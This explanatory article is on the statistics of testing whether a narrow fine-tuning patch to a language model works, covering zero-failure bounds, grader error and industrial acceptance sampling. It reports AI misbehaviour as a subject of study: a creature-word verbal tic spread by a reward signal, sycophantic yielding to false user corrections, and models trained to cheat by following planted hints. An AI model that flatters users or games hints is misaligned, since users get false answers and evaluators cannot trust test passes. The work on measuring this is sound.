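# How much evaluation evidence shows that a narrow behavioural patch generalizes

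## What is a narrow behavioural patch, and what would it mean for it to generalize?

A narrow behavioural patch is a small round of extra training, called fine-tuning, that a developer gives a language model to remove one unwanted behaviour, such as a verbal habit or a readiness to flatter. The developer then tests the patched model on some new inputs and decides whether to trust it. Choosing how many inputs to test, and of what kind, resembles a problem that factories have dealt with for about a century, in which an inspector examines a sample of parts and must pass or reject the whole lot. Whether the factories' methods suit language models depends on what a patch does to a model and what people mean by saying that a patch works.

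### The goblin habit

A well-documented defect of this sort is the subject of OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors more and more often. Users had complained in November 2025 that the new model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had run into a few goblins asked for them to go on the list. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT turned out to have risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. That did not look alarming at the time. (A rare word can nearly triple and still be rare.)

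With GPT-5.4, mentions of the creatures became more frequent again, and this time OpenAI looked at where they occurred. ChatGPT users can pick a personality, which is applied through a system prompt. A system prompt is standing instructions placed before the conversation. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions, a rate per response nearly 80 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

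The cause lay in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model produces answers, a reward signal scores them, and the procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had built a reward signal to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that signal scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. The signal applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but as mentions rose under that prompt during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. OpenAI's explanation is that the habit transferred, and that later training could then spread it further because the company reused the model's answers as training examples.

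OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. It also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to leave out goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the query, as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice in the same prompt. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the goblins back, which would only make sense if the model still had the tendency.

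None of these measures was a narrow patch in the strict sense. Retiring a personality and adding an instruction did not change the model itself, and the cleaned-up rewards and data were for later training. The case does show how easy it can be to measure a defect. A program can search for a word in every response ChatGPT gives, so OpenAI could count the defect in live traffic without writing a single test. The AI developer Anthropic notes in its testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, that graders that match strings of text are fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle when the same thing can take many forms. Even the creature words needed some judgment, because OpenAI found that "raccoon" and "ogre" were part of the tic while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

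Most behaviours that developers want to remove can't be detected by searching for a particular word. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish counting phrases, which measures surface language, from detecting sycophancy (undue agreement with the user), which requires comparing what the model endorsed with what the situation warranted. They add that banning a list of words can change a model's wording without changing its judgments.

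### What fine-tuning changes

A language model computes its replies using billions of numbers, called weights, that it learns during training. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a small, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts with correct responses, and training adjusts the weights to make such responses more likely. OpenAI's *Model optimization* lists correcting instruction-following failures as one use of this method. In reinforcement fine-tuning, which OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes, the developer supplies a grader that scores responses instead of fixed answers, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

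With either procedure, a developer who wants a model to stand by correct answers has to train it on example cases rather than inserting that rule directly. Training changes the model's weights, which also produce everything else the model does. A patch may therefore generalize well beyond its examples, or hardly beyond them, and it may also change behaviour that nobody meant to change.

Developers patch with small datasets partly because these are enough to change the behaviour they are looking at. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples, reports improvements with 50 to 100, and recommends starting with 50 good ones after setting up a way to evaluate the result. (OpenAI is now winding down the platform this advice covers.) Developers also tend to discover defects after the expensive part of training is over, as with GPT-5.5's goblins, and a developer who likes the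 rest of the model has little reason to start again.

### An invented example

Suppose a model gives way to a user's false correction in 8% of relevant conversations. For example, it correctly answers that the capital of Australia is Canberra, then apologises and agrees when the user says it is Sydney. Its developer fine-tunes it on 500 examples to fix this. The patched model then passes all 1,000 held-out probes, which are divided into 20 families of 50. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

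A probe is one test input, with the model's response graded as pass or fail. Anthropic's guide calls the input and its success criteria a task, and each attempt at it a trial, so a probe is a task tried once. A probe is held out if nobody used it to train, choose or revise the patch. Developers can easily use a probe to choose or revise a patch without noticing. For example, a developer who tests three versions of a patch on the same probes and keeps the best has used those probes to choose the patch, even if no version was trained on them.

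A probe family is a group of probes that share a template, a scenario or a method of writing. In one family, the user might claim to be a historian and give a wrong date; in another, the user might repeat a wrong sum with growing annoyance. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026), He, Jiang and colleagues trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint, then tried to train the cheating out. Their hints, like probes, fell into families. There were four, each with many templates: a claim that some authority had given the answer, a line of grading code, a metadata tag, and a system note.

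The grader is the person, program or model that decides whether a response is a failure. Grading responses to false corrections is harder than searching for "goblin", because the grader needs to know the right answer and decide whether the model gave way. A reply such as "you may be right, though most sources say Canberra" could be graded either way. Anthropic's standard for a good task is that two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict. A model grader costs more than text matching, and someone has to check its verdicts against human ones.

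The 8% is a share of the conversations in which a user makes a false correction. If those were one in a hundred of all conversations, the model would give way to a false correction in 8 of every 10,000. Real figures also vary a good deal with the denominator. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude, the company's model, for advice about their own lives. The figure was 25% in conversations about relationships and 18% in those where users pushed back against Claude's answer.

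If the 1,000 probes were as hard as the conversations behind the 8%, the invented model would have failed about 80 of them at its old rate. It failed none, so its behaviour has changed, at least on inputs like these. We can calculate how low a failure rate this result supports.

### Four things that "the patch works" can mean

A developer who reports that the patch works may be making any of these claims:

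- The model now behaves properly on the 500 examples it trained on.
- It behaves properly on new probes from the source that supplied those examples.
- It behaves properly in kinds of situation which that source does not contain.
- It has not become worse at anything else.

Checking the training cases takes one rerun, but success there may reflect little more than memorization. The usual safeguard, described in OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices*, is to split the collected examples into a training portion and a test portion. The test portion checks only whether the patch also works on new probes from the same source, because both portions lack whatever the collection lacked. If the user objects once, politely and in English, in every example, the test portion can't show what the model does on the fifth objection or when the false correction is in an attached document.

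The meaning of the clean run in the invented case therefore depends largely on where the 20 families came from. If the 500 training examples came from the same families, the run is evidence about new instances of familiar situations. If the developer wrote the families separately and kept them unlike the training examples, the run is some evidence about new situations, though it sampled only 20 kinds.

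Researchers often call the two cases in-domain and out-of-domain, as in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), and good results in the first do not guarantee good results in the second. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), Zhao, Wu and colleagues deliberately recreated the goblin habit by training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to mention goblins under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant". It did so in 56% of replies under that prompt and 39% under other prompts. They then repeated the training with a penalty for departing from the model's original behaviour when it had no system prompt. The resulting model mentioned goblins in 61% of replies under the training prompt but only 4.5% under other prompts. Testing only under the training prompt would have missed the almost ninefold difference between the two models under other prompts. This experiment added a habit, whereas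 a patch is meant to remove one. But a patch that teaches a model to hold its position when users push back also adds a habit, which could likewise appear mainly under the conditions used in training.

Detecting damage elsewhere requires different probes. If the invented patch had taught the model never to accept a correction, the model would pass all 1,000 probes, because each contains a false correction, but it would also reject corrections from users who were right. Including true corrections would reveal this problem. Anthropic's guide recommends testing both where a behaviour should occur and where it should not, which the company says it learned while tuning when Claude should search the web.

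*ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name* (Keverenge, 2026) describes an overcorrection of this kind. In September, users complained that ChatGPT opened nearly every reply with their name. OpenAI asked the model to use names less, apparently through an instruction rather than fine-tuning. By late November, some users found that it no longer used their names unless they told it to. A test that counted only unwanted names would have scored this change as a complete success.

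In a starker case, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B away from its own bad answers, which cut how often it cheated by following a hint from 71.9% to 0.6%. But the model then got only 0.7% of the hinted questions right, compared with 42.9% for the original model before it was taught to cheat. Such damage does not always show up in general benchmarks. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher fine-tuned five models to sound warmer. Error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and the models affirmed false beliefs more often, while standard benchmark scores stayed intact. The side effect can also be a behaviour with no obvious link to the target. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) presents cases where fine-tuning on one behaviour brings out another that earlier training had tied to the same character.

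### One patched model, or the recipe that made it

The 1,000 probes in the invented case tested one patched model, a fixed set of weights. They did not test the recipe, which consists of the 500 examples, the training method and its settings. If the developer ran the recipe again, it would start from a different random seed, which governs things like the order of the examples, and produce somewhat different weights. Not having tested the recipe hardly matters for deciding whether to release this particular model, but it matters a great deal to a developer who plans to apply the same 500 examples to next year's model or publish the recipe for others to use.

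Research papers mostly report on training recipes, so the sample size that matters for their claims is the number of models trained. He and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning reduced cheating in another model, GPT-OSS-20B, from 70.3% to an average of 5.9% over three seeds, with a spread of 0.8 points between them. The spread is sometimes far larger. Zhao and colleagues tried inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt openly asks for the unwanted behaviour so that the model will not show it without being asked. In one of their test conditions, the resulting rate of cheating on coding tasks averaged 23.3%, with a standard deviation of 17.4 points. With that much variation, a single run can look like a fair success or a clear failure, and a thousand more probes on that run would not show which result was typical.

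Crediting the recipe with an improvement also requires a comparison. After finding the 25% sycophancy rate in relationship conversations, Anthropic built synthetic training scenarios around the ways people push back and used them to train its next models. One of these, Claude Opus 4.7, showed half the sycophancy rate of its predecessor on relationship guidance and also improved in other areas of advice. This may be a case of a small, targeted dataset having an effect beyond its target, but much else changes between model generations, and Anthropic says that without a counterfactual it cannot tell how much the new data contributed. In the invented case, the natural comparison is to run the same 1,000 probes on the model before the patch. If that model also failed none of them, the patched model's clean run would be no evidence that the patch had done anything.

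## What does a run of held-out probes without a failure prove?

From a clean run of 1,000 probes, the developer can work out how often the patched model could give way to a false correction before such a run became implausible. The run does not show that the model never gives way, because a model that did so once in 10,000 times would still pass all 1,000 probes about nine times out of ten.

### The zero-failure bound

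Suppose the patched model has a failure rate p. It passes any one probe with probability 1 − p and, if the probes are independent, it passes n in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. At a failure rate of 1%, for example, the chance of passing 100 probes is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

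If 1,000 held-out probes produce no failures, the developer can rule out a true failure rate above 0.30% at 95% confidence. At any higher rate, a run with no failures would happen less than one time in twenty.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in a 1983 medical article on interpreting studies in which nothing had gone wrong. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths in their series of keyhole operations. They described the rule as valid for more than 30 patients. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) points out that the more familiar ways of calculating a margin of error don't work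 here. The textbook formula, for instance, gives a margin of plus or minus zero when the observed rate is zero.

Solving the same equation for n gives the number of clean probes that rules out a given failure rate:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean probes needed |
|---|---|
| 8% | 36 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A run of 36 probes without a failure is enough to rule out the old 8% failure rate, and the other 964 only lower the upper bound on the failure rate. Lowering that bound tenfold takes about ten times as many probes.

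A bound of 0.30% means up to about 3,000 failures per million conversations in which a user makes a false correction, compared with 80,000 at the old rate. If one conversation in a hundred contains a false correction, that is up to about 30 failures per million conversations overall, compared with 800 before the patch.

The figure of 3,000 is an upper bound, not a forecast, and the true number could be zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper 95% bounds can backfire when people use them in further predictions or decisions. The 95% confidence level also doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 0.30%, because that probability also depends on what the developer had reason to believe before the test. A later section covers this.

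### When some probes fail

Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published the general version of this calculation in 1934. If k of the n probes fail, the upper bound is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time. For 1,000 probes, the bound is 0.30% with no failures, 0.47% with one, 0.63% with two, and 0.77% with three. A developer who expects one failure and wants a bound of 0.30% needs about 1,600 probes.

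*CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the method to reinforcement learning policies, gives a similar example. To certify a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence takes about 45 episodes if none fails. It takes more once any fail, and the number grows rapidly as the observed rate approaches 5%. (How many failures a developer should tolerate is a question for acceptance plans, which the next section covers.)

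The Clopper-Pearson method can also give a lower limit. In *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how language models adapt to a user's state, human raters found 13 safety failures in 360 cases, a rate of 3.61%. The exact 95% interval runs from 1.94% to 6.10%. A two-sided interval like this splits the 5% between its two ends, so its upper limit is higher than a one-sided bound. For the invented clean run, the two-sided limit would be 0.37% instead of 0.30%.

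### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that the probes are independent draws from one distribution, so the result of one probe does not make the result of another more or less likely. Probes that come in twenty families of 50 similar ones are probably not independent, and a later section calculates how much this weakens the evidence. The calculation also assumes that the developer fixed the number of probes in advance, instead of stopping when the results looked good.

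The bound applies only to the distribution that the probes came from. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an extreme example in which every input that causes a failure lies in a region that the tests almost never reach but real users reach all the time. A clean result then puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment, however long the test is. Bounding the deployment failure rate requires an assumption about how the probe and deployment distributions are related, which the probes can't supply.

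The result also depends on the model's settings during the test. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a good reply one time and a bad one the next. Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, note that evaluators often generate a single reply per prompt or switch the randomness off, and that results without randomness may miss behaviour that appears in real use. If the developer in the invented case ran the 1,000 probes with the randomness off, the 0.30% would not apply to the model that users get.

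### The unpatched model as a control

A run without failures might also mean that the probes are too easy. Kaur recommends a positive control, a reference model known to have the problem, so that evaluators can measure how often their procedure brings it out. Kaur adds that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report this rate, and that without it nobody can judge how much a clean result proves. A developer who patches a model can use the unpatched version as the positive control.

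In the invented example, the unpatched model fails about 80 of the 1,000 probes. Only those 80 test the repair, because the unpatched model already passed the other 920. If the patch left a share s of the old failures in place, the model would pass all 80 with probability (1 − s)^80, which equals 5% when s is 3.7%. So the patch could have missed about one in 27 of the old failures. This agrees with the overall bound, because 3.7% of 8% is about 0.3%.

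The other 920 probes are still useful because they test whether the patch has made the model give in where it previously didn't. By the same formula, the rate of such new failures is at most 0.33%.

A developer who cares mainly about the repair could therefore collect probes that the unpatched model fails. If the patched model passed 1,000 of those, at most 0.30% of the old failures would remain, or 0.024% of relevant conversations. To find 1,000 such probes, the developer would have to run about 12,500 candidates on the unpatched model, which is practical if a program can write and grade them.

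Some of the 80 failures will have happened by chance, however. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, refused harmful requests. The verdict on a single reply matched the majority verdict over 20 replies to the same prompt 92.5% of the time. The unpatched model would therefore pass some of the failed probes on a second try, and a developer who keeps only the failed probes may credit the patch with those passes. Running the unpatched model several times on each probe reduces this problem.

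### How often a bad model passes

Kaur uses the term false certification for the chance that a model with a given failure rate completes a test without failing. The formula is again (1 − p)^n, with p set to a failure rate that someone is worried about. The table gives Kaur's percentages, plus a column for 1,000 probes calculated the same way.

| True failure rate | 250 probes | 520 | 1,000 | 2,100 | 10,000 |
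|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 36.8% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 90.5% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

The invented test would almost certainly expose a model that fails once in 100 probes. But a model that fails once in 1,000 would pass more than a third of the time. If the failure rate is one in 10,000, we should expect a pass whether or not the patch worked.

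Kaur applied this arithmetic to eight published evaluation suites. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed to keep the chance of false certification below 5% when the true failure rate is 1%. None has the 2,995 needed when the rate is 0.1%, and the largest has 2,100. AdvBench is a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, and even if a model passes all 520, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%. Kaur compared only the suites' sizes, assuming the same failure rates for all of them, so the audit doesn't rank their quality. The suites also differ in what they measure, since XSTest, the smallest, checks whether models refuse harmless requests.

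Developers could publish these bounds without further testing, but they seldom give readers enough information to calculate them. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result for a yes-or-no measure of harm that included the exact numbers of failures and trials.

### Comparing two models

Showing that one model's failure rate is below some limit takes far fewer prompts than showing that it is lower than another model's. A run of 299 prompts without a failure is enough to put a single model below 1%. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% (its "power") and a 5% chance of reporting a fall when there is none. A two-sided test, which can also detect a rise, needs 4,670.

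With 1,000 probes per model, the expected counts would be ten failures and five. Chance can easily move either count by two or three, so the two results will often overlap. At these rates, the eight suites in Kaur's audit had a 15% to 59% chance of detecting the improvement. In *PresenceBench*, for example, models had 6 safety failures in 72 cases under one set-up and 1 in 72 under the plain version. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to 15.7 percentage points, which includes zero, and *PresenceBench* treats the difference only as a hypothesis for further study.

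The invented developer has no such difficulty, because a difference of 80 failures to none is far larger than chance would explain. About 435 probes per model would be enough to detect even a patch that only halved the 8% failure rate. But 1,000 probes will probably not be enough to show whether a second version of the patch improves on a model that already fails less than 1% of the time.

Running the same probes on both models lets the developer look only at the probes where the verdict changed. In the best case, the new model fixes some old failures and creates none. Five changes would all be in the right direction by luck only one time in 32. At failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, about 1,350 shared probes would give an 80% chance of seeing at least five such changes. That is far fewer than 3,679, though random variation between replies would raise the number needed.

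### When the grader is wrong

All these figures assume that the grader is right every time, but a clean run can include failures that the grader missed. If the grader catches only 80% of failures, it reports them at a rate of 0.8p. The clean run limits that rate to 0.30%, so p could be as high as 0.37%.

An 80% detection rate is realistic. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark on how models use stored memories, checked its sycophancy grader against 50 human-labelled examples. The published percentages imply that the grader caught 25 of 31 failures. With so few examples, the true detection rate could be as low as 65%, which would raise the bound in the invented example to 0.46%. If the grader never catches some kind of failure, the clean run puts no limit on how often that kind occurs.

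Graders can also raise false alarms by flagging acceptable replies. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) built a sycophancy grader that matched the majority verdict of human labellers on 275 of 299 responses, but an overall agreement figure like this does not show how many of the 24 disagreements were false alarms and how many were missed failures. In the invented test, a grader that wrongly flagged even 5% of acceptable replies would have flagged about 50 of the 1,000. The grader flagged none, which is good evidence that it rarely raises false alarms on these probes. This is not evidence that it catches failures, because a grader that passed everything would give the same result.

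False alarms matter when the grader reports failures. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1% and the grader flags 1% of acceptable replies. In 1,000 probes, it will flag about ten acceptable replies and one real failure, so the raw failure rate will be about eleven times the true rate. A person can correct this by reading the eleven flagged replies, but finding missed failures by hand would mean reading the other 989.

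There is also a standard correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for graders that are language models. In terms of failures it is:

p = (f − a) / (s − a)

Here f is the share of all replies that the grader flags, s is the share of real failures that it flags, and a is the share of acceptable replies that it flags. If the grader flags 15 replies in 1,000, with s at 80% and a at 1%, the corrected failure rate is 0.005/0.79, or about 0.63%.

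For rare failures the formula is very sensitive to a, which the developer has to estimate from replies that people have labelled. If the grader wrongly flags 2 of 200 acceptable replies, the estimate of a is 1%, but the 95% interval runs from 0.12% to 3.6%. Over that range, the corrected failure rate falls from 1.7% to below zero. Estimating a well enough to detect a failure rate of 0.1% would take more than 10,000 labels, over ten times as many as having people label all 1,000 replies. Lee and colleagues likewise find that correcting a model's verdicts has the greatest advantage over using human labels directly when the true rate is near 50%. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, none of the seven graders they examined was accurate enough for the correction to outperform using human labels directly.

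The human labels are also open to dispute. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), four people graded answers from a sycophancy test and reached a kappa of 0.63, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model grader matched their majority verdict slightly better than they matched one another. Nearly all of its errors were answers it marked incorrect that the people had accepted, so testing more answers would not average the errors out.

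Even with good labels, the correction works only if the grader makes errors at the same rates on the test as on the labelled examples. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states this assumption, having measured a grader's error rates on 164 pairs of review comments and applied them to 65,704. But the form of an answer alone can change how well a grader works. In *Grading the Grader* (2026), a grader recognised 97% of a data-analysis system's correct results when a follow-up prompt had made the system state its final figure plainly, and 35% without that prompt. Graders also differ in what they count as a failure. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) points out that ELEPHANT, an earlier sycophancy benchmark, can count warranted warmth towards the user as a failure, whereas its own benchmark scores empathy separately from unwarranted agreement. Error rates measured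 under one of these definitions do not carry over to the other.

Comparisons between models are especially vulnerable to grader error. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions. One model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the grader was much worse at judging its answers. Without any correction, the better model appeared about 13 points behind. A correction that used the same grader error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

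A patched model and its predecessor are two different models in this sense. The old model apologised and agreed that the capital was Sydney, which any grader should catch. If the new model still gives way, it may do so more subtly, by saying that the user could well be right. A developer who measures the grader's detection rate on the old model's failures may therefore overestimate it for the new model, and the clean run provides no failures from the new model to check that estimate against. One remedy is to write replies that give way subtly, mix them with the real ones and count how many the grader catches.

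## What do industrial acceptance plans and AQL tables promise?

The bounds in the previous section describe a finished test. Factory inspectors usually decide beforehand how many items to check, the sample size n, and how many defective ones to tolerate, the acceptance number c. Under this acceptance plan, they accept the batch if the sample contains c or fewer defective items. Most inspectors look up n and c in tables arranged by acceptable quality limit (AQL), the worst average defect rate that the buyer still considers satisfactory. The AQL mainly protects the seller, although its name sounds like a guarantee for the buyer.

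### From Bell Labs to ISO 2859

Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Telephone Laboratories published a method of sampling inspection in 1929 and a set of tables in 1940. *Brief History of ANSI/ASQ Z1.4* (Vandenbemden, 2024) credits Dodge and his colleagues with several ideas that inspectors still use, including double sampling and the separate risks of the producer and the consumer. During the Second World War, the US Army needed to buy munitions without testing every item, because testing a shell destroys it. It issued its own tables in 1942 and 1943. In 1950, a military standard called MIL-STD-105A combined these tables with a Navy set and research at Columbia University, according to *Choosing a Sampling Plan*, part of a handbook from NIST, the US standards agency. The American National Standards Institute adopted a later version as Z1.4 in 1971, and the International Organization for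 Standardization (ISO) adopted it as ISO 2859 in 1974.

The military cancelled its standard in 1995, but both civilian versions are in force. ISO published the third edition of ISO 2859-1, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), in January 2026 to replace the 1999 edition. The American Society for Quality still sells the 2003 text of Z1.4, reissued in 2018, as the current edition. Vandenbemden (2026), in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, reports plans to revise Z1.4. The versions differ in some acceptance numbers, so an inspector should note which one a contract specifies.

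### What a plan accepts and rejects

In a factory, a lot is the collection of items that the inspector must accept or reject as a whole, such as 5,000 bolts. For a patch, we can treat each reply to a false correction as an item, and all such replies that the patched model will ever give as the lot. The probes are then the sample. (A later section covers where this comparison breaks down.)

Consider a plan with n = 200 and c = 5. The chance that it accepts is the chance of finding 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 defects in the sample. If the true defect rate is p and the items are independent, that is:

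P(accept) = sum over k from 0 to c of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n items are defective. When c is zero, only the first term remains, and the formula becomes the (1 − p)^n of the previous section. The operating characteristic (OC) curve plots this chance against p. These are some points on the curve for the 200-item plan:

| True defect rate | Chance of acceptance |
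|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 98% |
| 2% | 79% |
| 3% | 44% |
| 4.6% | 10% |
| 5% | 6% |

The producer cares most about the top of this table, and the consumer about the bottom. The producer's risk is the chance that the plan rejects a lot exactly at the AQL, which is about 2% if the AQL is 1%. The rejectable quality level (RQL) is a defect rate at which the plan should usually reject a lot, and the consumer's risk is the chance that the plan accepts a lot that bad. At a consumer's risk of 10%, a common choice in industry, this plan has an RQL of 4.6%.

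The chance that an accepted lot is bad differs from the consumer's risk because it also depends on how many bad lots the producer submits. If the producer never makes a bad lot, the buyer will never accept one, whatever the plan.

The upper bounds in the previous section are RQLs with a consumer's risk of 5%. A plan that allows no failures in 1,000 probes has an RQL of 0.30%, and one that allows up to three has an RQL of 0.77%.

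### Looking up a plan

Suppose a buyer receives 5,000 bolts and has agreed an AQL of 1% with the supplier. The last edition of the military standard, the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), gives the following procedure:

1. Find the row for the lot size. A lot of 5,000 belongs in the row for 3,201 to 10,000.
2. Choose an inspection level. Buyers normally use level II, which leads to code letter L. Levels I and III give smaller and larger samples.
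3. Turn to the table of single sampling plans for normal inspection. Letter L means a sample of 200.
4. Read across to the column for an AQL of 1%. The two numbers there are 5 and 6, so the buyer accepts the lot with up to five defects and rejects it with six or more.

The plan whose curve we have just looked at accepts a lot with five defects in a sample of 200, or 2.5%, although the buyer asked for 1%. The AQL refers to the average quality of the supplier's process, and a process that averages exactly 1% will often produce three or four defects in a sample of 200 by chance. If the buyer accepted only two or fewer, about 32% of such lots would fail. The table allows for this chance variation, but as a result worse lots can also pass. ANSI's *ISO 2859-1:2026*, an article introducing the new edition, repeats a common misreading when it explains a 1% AQL as allowing no more than one defective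 item in 100.

For an AQL of 0.1%, the smallest sample in the military standard is 125, with no defects allowed. A developer who chose this plan because one failure in 1,000 sounds strict would still have a 28% chance of passing a model that fails 1% of the time. The RQL, the failure rate at which a model still passes 10% of the time, is 1.8%, about 18 times the AQL.

### The switching rules

The standards deal with this weakness by following a supplier over many lots. Inspection starts at the normal level and changes according to the supplier's record. In the 1989 military standard the main rules are:

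| Change | When |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two of the last five or fewer consecutive lots fail |
| Tightened to normal | Five lots in a row pass |
| Normal to reduced | Ten lots in a row pass with few defects in total, production is steady, and the buyer wants less inspection |
| Reduced to normal | A lot fails, a result is borderline, or production becomes irregular |
| Stop accepting on samples | Five lots in total fail under tightened inspection |

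For code letter L and an AQL of 1%, tightened inspection keeps the sample at 200 but lowers the acceptance number from five to three. Lots that are 2% defective would then pass 43% of the time instead of 79%. At 4.6% defective, the first two lots would both fail about four times in five, and those two failures would be enough to trigger tightened inspection. Almost every later lot would then fail, and the buyer would soon stop accepting lots until the supplier had corrected the problem.

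Reduced inspection lowers the sample to 80. The buyer accepts the lot with two or fewer defects and rejects it with five or more. With three or four, the buyer accepts the lot but returns to normal inspection for the next one. This is a very weak test by itself, since a lot that is 4.6% defective would pass about 69% of the time. A buyer would risk that only with a supplier who had a long run of good lots. The 2026 edition also lets qualified suppliers skip inspection of some randomly chosen lots.

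ISO says its scheme protects the consumer through the switching rules, and it intends the scheme for a continuing series of lots from one producer using one process. The Department of Defense warned that the AQL alone does not give the chance of accepting an individual lot. A developer deciding whether to release one patch has only one lot and no record of earlier lots. A plan taken from the AQL table without the switching rules therefore lacks most of the protection the standard's designers intended for the buyer.

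### The same plan under another number

A separate standard, ISO 2859-2, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020), covers lots that stand alone. Users look up its plans by limiting quality, another name for the RQL, with a consumer's risk of about 10%. For a lot of 3,201 to 10,000 items and a limiting quality of 5%, the table gives a sample of 200 and an acceptance number of five.

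The other standard lists exactly this plan under an AQL of 1%, because it lists plans by a defect rate they will nearly always accept rather than one they will usually reject (the RQL). Someone deciding whether to trust a patch needs the RQL, because they are in the consumer's position even if they work for the company that made the patch. If a developer reports that a model "passed at an AQL of 1%", a reader should ask for n and c and work out the RQL.

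### A plan for the patch

A developer can also start from both limits and calculate the plan from them. For the invented patch, suppose the developer would be content with a failure rate of 0.1%, would not want to release a model with a rate of 1%, and accepts a 5% risk of error at each limit.

*On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard search for the smallest plan that satisfies two such limits. The search starts with an acceptance number of zero. The consumer's limit sets a minimum sample size, because a short test lets too many bad models through. The producer's limit sets a maximum, because a long test gives a good model more chances to fail. If the minimum is larger than the maximum, no plan with that acceptance number works, and the search tries the next one.

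| Failures tolerated (c) | Minimum n, for the 1% limit | Maximum n, for the 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 51 |
| 1 | 473 | 355 |
| 2 | 628 | 818 |

The smallest plan that works uses 628 probes and allows up to two failures. It accepts a model with a 1% failure rate just under 5% of the time and rejects a model with a 0.1% failure rate about 2.6% of the time.

The 299 probes in the first row give the same protection against a 1% failure rate with less than half the testing. But a model with a 0.1% failure rate, which the developer would be happy with, would fail this test 26% of the time and go back for more training. Retraining costs money and might introduce new side effects.

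Comparing the two plans with the invented test of 1,000 probes shows what each does between the limits. The figures are the chances of acceptance:

| True failure rate | 299 probes, c = 0 | 628 probes, c = 2 | 1,000 probes, c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 86% | 99.6% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 97% | 37% |
| 0.3% | 41% | 71% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 39% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 0.0% |

The 628-probe plan is much more likely to pass good models, but also mediocre ones. A model with a failure rate of 0.3% would pass about seven times in ten. A developer who would regret releasing such a model should set the RQL at 0.3% instead of 1% and run more probes.

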